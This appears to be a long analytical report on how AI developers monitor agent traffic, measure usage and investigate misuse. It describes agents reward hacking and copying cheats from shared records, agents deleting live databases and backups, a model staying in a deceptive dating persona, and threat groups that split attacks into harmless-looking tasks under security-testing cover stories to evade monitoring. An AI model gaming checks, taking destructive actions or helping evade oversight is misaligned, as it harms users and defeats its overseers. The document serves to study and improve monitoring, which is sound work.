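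If a campaign differs from ordinary traffic, a developer can catch it by watching for longer. The best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D measures how much the campaign changes a typical week's score. If α is 1% and D is 0.5, that is about nine weeks, which is longer than the main API logs last (30 or 55 days). The developer could keep adding up weekly scores after deleting the text, but reviewers would then have less to read when the test raised an alarm.

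The proportion of hostile accounts matters even more. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests. When the share was 2.5% or lower, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target. The method did much better when other evidence had already identified some of the group. Given 30% of the group's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the group, though its thresholds were chosen using the correct answers. A developer might find that first 30% through payment or network records and use stored text to find the rest.

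### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these monitors look for a malicious person behind the requests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, a harm that needs no such person. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Honest code failed that test, but an agent could pass it by breaking the instructions and writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

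Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up traced this increase to one sentence telling agents that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

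Many agents still copied a cheat after it had been caught. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' previous work, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

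The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw one. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

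For a developer, this evidence differs from that of the monitoring studies because each cheat was visible in the code that an agent submitted, so a good classifier could have caught it without any history. With linked records, the developer could also see where the cheating began and how it was spreading. If agents from several companies worked on one code repository, the developer might see a little cheating on many accounts, with no account standing out. The odds calculation would help little, because the cheating could spread without any account holder being malicious. Closing the account where the cheating began would also leave its code in the repository, where other agents could copy it.

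The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar spread in a separate Google DeepMind simulation, in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, a way to exploit the flaw had spread through their shared library, and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted agents that were already inclined to cheat as well as leading others to do so. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

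### From test sets to live traffic

Some monitors score well because of how researchers built the test. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) examined CoSafe, a set of 1,800 conversations. Every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message, so a program that only counted messages would score perfectly. On the researchers' own synthetic conversations, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of about 1. On conversations written by people, its AUC fell to 0.695, while another classifier, Qwen3Guard, still scored 0.997. A developer therefore can't tell from synthetic scores alone how well a monitor will do on conversations written by people.

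The balance of harmful and harmless traffic in these tests is also unrealistic. Harmful cases made up about half of the divided-task test by Pramod and colleagues, and about 1 in 100 in the sparsest published test by Brown and colleagues in 2026, where the gain from linking had already narrowed. Nobody outside the developers knows the true share, but if it were 1 in 10,000, it would be a hundred times lower than in that sparsest test.

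Anthropic has used cross-request monitoring on live traffic. When it launched Claude's ability to operate computers in October 2024, it had a model summarise each interaction and then summarise hundreds of those summaries, usually from a single user. Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed them. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam. Sumers and colleagues do not report how much misuse the system missed or how often it flagged honest users. Their account also does not establish how much the system gained by linking requests.

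The behaviour of honest users also changes over time. In Khilar's data, one measure of coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the same log, so a threshold that worked in one period may not work in the next. Khilar has published a program that measures this coordination, and a developer could run it on its own logs.

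## Developers' measurements of how customers use agents

Developers also analyse their traffic to learn what agents ordinarily do and how closely people supervise them. Nearly all the figures below come from Anthropic and describe Claude. Anthropic warns that patterns of use and risk may differ for agents built on other companies' models.

### Counting conversations without reading them

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and many customers would object if they tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system in which models do most of the reading:

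1. A model summarises what the user wanted from each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. Software drops any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

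An analyst might then see a group called "process insurance claims" and its size, but none of the conversations in it.

The method sorts ordinary conversations well. It assigned 94% of 19,476 invented chats to the right one of 20 broad topics, and 84% of a similar set about harmful subjects. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 real conversations for private information, they found it in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model also made these privacy judgements, and it had scored 98% on a set of difficult test cases. People read 200 conversations to check the summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes omitted some of the user's requests.

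Dropping small groups protects customers but hides rare events. *CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum size for a group. Suppose 1,000 sampled conversations came from the insurance fraudster in the earlier example. The software would put most of them in a large group about ordinary claims. If the conversations were unusual enough to form their own group, the software would drop that group because only one customer was involved.

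Anthropic removes this minimum when it uses Clio to look for misuse, and authorised staff can then trace a group to particular accounts. These searches cover part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API but exclude trusted organisations with ZDR.

### What API customers hand over

Tamkin and colleagues published results only for consumers' chats with Claude. Anthropic later published comparable figures for API customers in the September 2025 Economic Index, part of a series of reports on the work people give Claude. It sampled 1 million API records from the previous month and matched them to a standard list of tasks that US workers do. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 44%, and office administration for about 10%.

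In 77% of the records, customers had largely delegated the task, which Anthropic calls "automation". Only 12% showed "augmentation", such as refining a draft or learning something with Claude's help. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the two patterns were nearly equally common.

Later reports show API use spreading within business. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) reports that office administration had risen to 13% of records by November 2025, and that correcting software errors alone made up a tenth. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) reports that two kinds of work at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months: sales outreach, and automated trading and market monitoring.

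The same report found that the automated share of API use had fallen sharply. Businesses may have become more hands-on, but a change in the sample could also explain the drop. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic, and people often steer it as it works. It also splits a coding job into small API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks, so an afternoon's programming could appear in the Index as dozens of tasks. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the API figures cover more than the agents customers build.

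In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its week-long samples with continuous daily sampling and acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. It found that the same kind of output could involve very different amounts of supervision. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of conversation, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt.

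### A million tool calls

An Economic Index record is one prompt and its response, so the hail claim could produce 40 records. The agent-autonomy study of February 2026 examined agents' actions more directly, but it also counted single steps. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude assess each one, along with the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

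| Claude's assessment | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| A person is involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person is involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% |
| The action is irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages handles a lot of human text without any human supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. That is reasonable for people who appear in the text, but the text would not show a supervisor who approves payments in another program, so the true figure could be higher than Anthropic's.

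Claude also rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Calls that built hidden ways to steal API keys averaged 6.0 for risk, and calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were tests, and it uses the scores only to compare actions. The risk scores describe what could happen if an action went wrong, so they don't measure how often actions did go wrong.

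Anthropic says it did not link API requests into whole runs mainly because it knows little about how customers build their agents, and because the designs vary and change quickly. In 2025, many of the most advanced agents still worked in a single conversation, but by early 2026 some systems had several agents working for hours. Anthropic decided not to guess which design produced each request. It calls for research across the industry on ways to link requests while protecting privacy.

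In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. New users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have stopped approving every step and started intervening when something looked wrong. Anthropic could also count the users in a later study, which covered about 235,000 people and roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

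### From calls to agents

A busy agent counts many times in a sample of tool calls. Suppose one supervised coding agent makes 730 calls a day, while 27 unsupervised email agents make 10 each. A person is involved in 73% of the 1,000 calls but in the work of only one of the 28 agents. If people instead supervised only the email agents, they would be involved in 27% of the calls and in the work of 27 of the 28 agents.

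Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents agents that make many calls in sequence, as coding agents do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls but might account for a much smaller share of agents.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, so it doesn't show how many runs included one. If every run took 40 calls, there would be 32 irreversible actions per 100 runs. They could be spread across 32% of runs, with one in each, or concentrated in as few as 0.8% of runs if they all came from agents that only sent emails. If every run took 125 calls, the same rate could mean that every run included one irreversible action.

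The share of calls is more useful for planning checks on individual actions. A developer that wanted to pause every irreversible action for approval would have to pause about 8,000 calls in a million. That figure does not measure how much damage each call could do, since one command can delete a single file or a whole folder.

### Traffic missing from the samples

Anthropic defines its "first-party API" as traffic sent directly through its own interface, which excludes Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. A sample of first-party traffic, however large, therefore leaves out customers who use Anthropic's models only through those platforms.

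| Published figures | ZDR traffic | Traffic through cloud companies | Main risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, 2024 | Excluded | Excluded, like all API use | Results may not apply to API agents at all |
| Economic Index, August 2025 data | Not specified; the sampled customers made up about half of first-party API use | Excluded | The other half may delegate more or less |
| Economic Index, March and June 2026 | Not specified in the main text | Excluded | Coding may look too common |
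| Tool calls, February 2026 | Not specified in the main text | Outside the public API | Risk may look too low |

The August 2025 sample left out half of the first-party API's traffic. If 77% of the records from the sampled half were automated, the figure for the whole API could be anywhere from 38.5%, if none of the missing traffic was automated, to 88.5%, if all of it was. The extremes are unlikely, but taking more records from the same customers wouldn't narrow the range.

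Anthropic left customers with zero data retention (ZDR) out of Clio's analyses and may have done the same in its later studies. Banks and hospitals have more reason than most to choose ZDR or to buy models through a cloud company they already use. Leaving them out would probably make finance and medicine look less common than they are, and the average risk of an agent's actions look too low. The effect on measured supervision is harder to predict, because regulated companies may require more human approval but may also run large automated systems that nobody checks step by step.

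Studies outside Anthropic suggest that usage patterns depend heavily on the product. Anthropic cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues (2025) of usage at the AI search company Perplexity, where productivity and learning tasks dominated. It also cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people. The survey's findings broadly agree with Anthropic's figures on human involvement and don't depend on API logs, although practitioners may not describe their own supervision accurately.

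### What agent makers disclose

The companies that build agents know things that model developers don't, such as which tools an agent can use and who approves its actions, but they publish little of this information. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT models, Claude or Google's Gemini. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information about testing by outsiders.

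Twelve of the 30 agents in the Index offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. For many of the business products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Once deployed, six of these products could respond to an event such as a new email without any human involvement. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that people were involved in up to 73% of tool calls, because the Index counts products, however much they are used, rather than tool calls.

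The Index measures disclosure, so an empty entry may mean only that a company keeps its safety work private. Only four of the 30 companies gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check the entries. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as the insurance agent in the earlier example and many others that API customers build.

Knowledge of how an agent works and how it is used can be split between companies. One example is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up agents for sales and support. HubSpot provides the platform, its customers configure the agents, and OpenAI supplies the models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect how the model works. Knowledge is split further in nine of the 30 products, which let users choose between models from different companies.

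### Accidents at customers

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus but was part of Cursor, another company's coding tool. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, it found an access key in the startup's code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the agent then apologised, but wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator, which makes Anthropic seem more directly involved than it was.

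In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups restored only some of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*).

News outlets have reported two more cases. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a programmer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to mishandled junctions, which are Windows folders that link to other folders. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

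The largest count comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which lists 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The list also can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many companies didn't disclose their accidents.

These accounts don't establish whether Anthropic learned of the accidents from its own data or from the press. Its usage studies probably wouldn't have revealed them. A single deleted database would form too small a group to appear in the results, and the risk scores cover only what might go wrong. The examples of harm that Tamkin and colleagues found with Clio's safety searches all involved people breaking Anthropic's rules, and a customer whose agent makes a mistake usually hasn't broken them.

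A real-time classifier would also have had difficulty, because programmers routinely delete test databases and the command can look the same when the database is live. In the July case, a classifier that read the same conversation as Claude could easily have made the same mistake. Human reviewers could not have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds.

The text an agent produces after an accident is much more revealing. If an agent reports that it has destroyed live data, that report passes through the developer's servers. A developer could search its stored logs for such reports and ask the customers what had happened. The search would be most likely to succeed with the developer's own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It would miss customers with zero data retention (ZDR), customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and any agent that stopped before it detected the damage.

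## Agent-run campaigns described in threat reports

Studies of ordinary usage reveal little about rare offenders. In threat-intelligence reports, developers and security firms describe particular groups they caught misusing a model or service. Anthropic gives many of these groups a number prefixed with GTG, which stands for "Generative Threat Group".

The reports are the best public evidence of how much a developer can learn about a hostile agent. However, at least three of the four main hacking campaigns below involved Claude Code, whose sessions Anthropic can link, so they probably show more than Anthropic can usually see of an agent.

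### From a lead to a published case

An investigation starts with a lead. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Lead | Example | Data the lead probably came from |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's verdict | A biology classifier blocked a grant application, and staff then investigated | The text of the request as it passed |
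| Known hostile infrastructure | Anthropic's systems banned two accounts linked to a North Korean hacking campaign before they had sent a prompt | Account and network data |
| Grouped conversations | Clio turned up a Russian-speaking malware developer | Stored conversations |
| Staff hunting for misuse | GTG-2002, an extortionist | Stored conversations |
| Other people's published research | North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities | Published details, matched against accounts |
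| A private tip | GTG-04001, a Russian influence operation | Outsiders' knowledge of the people involved |

After detecting a campaign, a developer's staff read stored conversations and look for connected accounts. Anthropic detected GTG-1002, an espionage group, in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping its operation. The company banned accounts as it identified them and used Claude to analyse the data. If the group's accounts had been on zero data retention (ZDR), staff would have had little text from earlier conversations to read.

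Anthropic traced nine months of a Chinese group's work against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases, although it deletes ordinary API text within 30 days. Anthropic doesn't explain where the older records came from. Its systems may have flagged some of the text, in which case it can keep that text for up to two years, or the group may have used a product with longer retention.

The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts. Users often help by revealing details about themselves. The people behind three Iranian accounts hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. Anthropic confirmed some of their roles from public sources. It states how confident it is in some attributions. For example, it has only low confidence that a user who tracked Uyghurs in Syria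 was a contractor for Chinese state security.

After the bans, Anthropic adjusts its detection systems and passes information to authorities, other companies and sometimes victims. This information includes indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses, domains and file names that other organisations can look for in their own records. The public report contains only some of what the investigators found. In the 2025 report, even the sample prompts and ransom notes are simulations, so readers can't examine the originals.

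### GTG-2002: extortion with a coding agent

GTG-2002 was a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Anthropic says the criminal used Claude Code both for advice and to carry out the attacks. Claude Code scanned thousands of possible entry points, collected passwords during break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It also studied victims' finances to set the ransom demands, and it wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, though Anthropic says some were higher. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story about authorised security testing.

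Anthropic found the campaign through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, so staff apparently went looking for misuse without an alert prompting them. It then began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers were not good enough. Anthropic does not report whether any victim paid, and it would not normally know unless the criminal told Claude or a victim came forward.

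### GTG-1002: how much of the work did the AI do?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more autonomous operation. GTG-1002, which Anthropic considers a Chinese state-sponsored group, targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

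The group built its own framework around Claude Code. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks, handed them to separate Claude agents and kept track of the campaign across sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Researchers simulate this method in tests of divided tasks, and the group used it in real attacks. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

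The disguise worked until, in Anthropic's words, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Anthropic doesn't say which system detected the attack or how long the group had been operating by then. The phrase suggests that the group was detected because it persisted over many requests, but it doesn't show whether a monitor linked those requests or a classifier eventually flagged one of them.

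Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and speed of requests and the pattern of activity.

The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. In these examples, people accounted for about 1% to 14% of the total working time. If we counted important decisions instead, their share would be much larger.

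Anthropic could also measure only the work that passed through Claude. Someone had to build the framework, choose the targets, and check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. Much of this work may have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it, in which case the human share was higher than the 10 to 20% it estimated. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams, whose later work Anthropic does not describe.

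Security researchers criticised the report for giving outsiders too little to check, and some doubted that the AI had been as autonomous as described. The report contains no victims' names, no indicators of compromise and no explanation of why Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. A company that suspected it was among the 30 targets couldn't use the report to search its own records for signs of the attack.

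Anthropic's public response has dealt with only part of this. It said in the report that it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. That may have helped the victims, but it doesn't let other researchers test the claims. Anthropic also corrected its web summary the day after publication, changing the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The September 2026 report gives indicators for several newer cases, including GTG-20006, but none for GTG-1002.

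The account may be accurate despite the missing indicators. Anthropic had access to the conversations, and it published unflattering details such as the success of a simple cover story. But outsiders have to take its word for the 80 to 90% figure and the attribution.

### GTG-20006 and GTG-10007: agents that keep working

Two cases in the September 2026 report involve agents that carried on for long periods without a person directing each step.

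GTG-20006 spied on government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Other automated jobs renewed stolen access and collected files from victims' cloud storage. People still decided whom to target and refined the instructions that guided Claude Code.

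More than 20 organisations appeared in the group's plans, reconnaissance or live operations. The group took email records from at least eight organisations and stole a drone company's software development kit. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

Microsoft independently found one of the group's techniques, which reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, and published a description of it in July 2026. This supports part of the account but doesn't confirm what Claude did.

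GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and ran what Anthropic calls agent swarms, in which a lead agent divided the work among many subagents. The agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue an old campaign. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule, gathering public material such as US military contract postings.

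Another set of agents looked for flaws in security products. In one month, work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. In their own lab, the operators confirmed some flaws in another security product. They also took student data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems.

Anthropic reports that the team's hands-on intrusions were all against targets in China, which seems to conflict with its report that the team retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Automated agents may have taken those records, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

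| Group | Access to Claude | How Anthropic found it | Organisations | What stayed out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Claude Code | Staff hunting for misuse | At least 17 potentially affected | Whether anyone paid |
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code, inside the group's own framework | Sustained activity triggered detection | About 30 targeted, a handful breached | Human work away from Claude; what other teams did with the access |
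| GTG-20006 | Claude Code for at least some of the work | Not stated | More than 20 targeted | What Russia did with the stolen material |
| GTG-10007 | Not stated | Not stated | About 50 targeted | Who received the intelligence digests |

The counts of organisations measure different things, so 50 targets for GTG-10007 do not imply more damage than 17 organisations for GTG-2002. An organisation can count as a target even if an agent only scanned its systems.

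The last two cases would be especially useful if Anthropic had explained how it found them. GTG-10007 used subagents and saved notes, which make an agent's work hard to reassemble from separate API requests. Anthropic evidently reassembled much of that work. But without knowing how GTG-10007 accessed Claude, we can't tell whether Anthropic has become better at linking API requests or was following Claude Code sessions, which is easier.

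### Misuse through the API

A single exchange may reveal little about the operation behind it, as one API case shows. GTG-15001, a Chinese studio, ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles users saw were Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking. The studio reached Claude through resellers.

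The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. In a few sampled conversations, some with users who disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character.

A classifier would have had trouble distinguishing one of these conversations from a chat on an honest companion app, where users know they are talking to an AI. Anthropic had more evidence because the studio also used Claude to build the apps, which is probably how Anthropic learned of developer documents describing features that hid the apps' real behaviour from app-store reviewers. If the studio had written its software with another company's model, Anthropic might have seen only millions of flirtatious messages.

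GTG-54006 was easier to recognise. Someone in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that called Claude and asked for political fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The user rotated through 29 accounts, but software could match the repeated format across them. Anthropic found matching videos on several social media channels, but couldn't identify which channels had published all of the output.

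Someone can also misuse an API without running a model. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) was investigating a break-in at an organisation where attackers had kept their access for several months. It found malware, which it named SesameOp, that used OpenAI's Assistants API to communicate with the attackers. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the malware collected them, carried them out on the victim's machines and left encrypted results in the account.

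After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an API key and the account behind it. OpenAI's review confirmed that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used OpenAI's models. SesameOp was therefore not an AI agent, even though one of its files had "OpenAIAgent" in its name.

A classifier designed to catch harmful prompts would have had no prompt to check, and a human reviewer could not have read the stored messages because they were encrypted. The account might have stood out in OpenAI's usage data, since it is unusual for an account to store messages but never run a model. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft reports that this pattern raised an alarm. Microsoft found the malware because it could examine the infected machines, which OpenAI could not do.

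### When a campaign leaves the model

Influence operations show the same limit. GTG-04001 was a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced material for a local radio station. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts. Claude also drafted staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. After the operators scored employees' articles, Claude recommended which employees to keep and which to dismiss.

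Most of the text looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Outside reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. Without that information, a monitor would have had to detect the operation from the consistent political slant of one radio station's output, which many honest stations also have.

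Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot directly follow an influence operation once the operation is live. It then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms. It rated GTG-04001 as Category Four on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads, because the content went out daily on FM radio and through local news outlets. Anthropic could not have determined how far the content had spread from the conversations alone.

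Sometimes users report what happened. A group in Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets, then test-fired one. The test seems to have failed, since within hours the group asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. In Mali, by contrast, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system that runs on the state's own computers with other models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but that did not stop the finished system.

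OpenAI's recent reports mostly describe people using ChatGPT, so they contain less about agents on its API. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, reported that offenders usually combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other tools, and may use several companies' models. The full version, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes cases of romance scams and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices.

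An investigation can also uncover much more than the text that started it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators controlled a fake research centre that employed people in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Much of what the centre published seems to have been original research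 by employees who didn't know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI could therefore see unusually well how the operation described itself, but had a poor view of its actual output. Reports to a superior are useful evidence of what operators intended, but operators have reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level.

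Google publishes threat reports too. Anthropic mentions a tracker that Google released in 2026 on attempts to copy AI models by collecting their answers.

### Selection and the missing failures

Anthropic says the cases it selected for its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but they don't reliably indicate how common it is.

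The cases Anthropic publishes can differ greatly from the other activity it finds. The five biology cases it published were all potentially dangerous, but when it separately searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, some found by automated safeguards and others by its investigators. Even this larger sample contains only accounts that were caught, so it can't show what share of misuse Anthropic detects. The 832 accounts could be 83% of 1,000 accounts misusing Claude in this way, or about 8% of 10,000.

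The sample may also overrepresent careless users. The Iranian users who named their employers were easier to identify than users who didn't. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often indicate an unsophisticated offender, and that more skilled offenders hide their intentions in plausible-looking work. A customer who splits a task between several developers' models would be even harder to catch, and so is less likely to appear in any company's report.

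A change in what developers detect can be mistaken for a change in crime. Anthropic concluded from the 832 accounts that high-risk offenders now stand out more by how they organise AI agents than by technical skill. It then updated its classifiers to detect such offenders, so next year's bans will probably include more of them even if their real number stays the same.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period covered by the September report. The models' stronger safeguards may well have deterred attackers, and one Chinese AI company did give up on Fable and switch to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. But Anthropic may also have failed to detect some attacks.

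None of the reports gives a miss rate, the share of misuse that the developer failed to catch. A developer could estimate it from outside tips. Suppose journalists and security firms report 20 operations, and the developer finds from its records that it had already caught 15. If those 20 were typical, the developer would be missing about a quarter. They probably wouldn't be typical, because outsiders are more likely to notice a public propaganda campaign than a quiet theft of data. But even a rough estimate would be more informative than another list of operations the developer caught.

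The September report contains a hint of what such a check might find. Anthropic learned of two of the report's nine influence operations through tips. One was GTG-04001, and the other was GTG-54004, a small Kenyan campaign that Anthropic found after OpenAI warned it about related activity. These numbers can't show what share of operations Anthropic misses, because it chose the nine for their interest and doesn't say how many other tips concerned accounts it had already banned.

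## Cases in which the account holder was not the real user

A developer investigating misuse normally starts with the account that sent the requests. In several cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the account holder was either an innocent business or a false identity. Hackers used API keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. Chinese AI companies sent Claude their own customers' questions through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A platform for life scientists used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

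### Hacking on a victim's key

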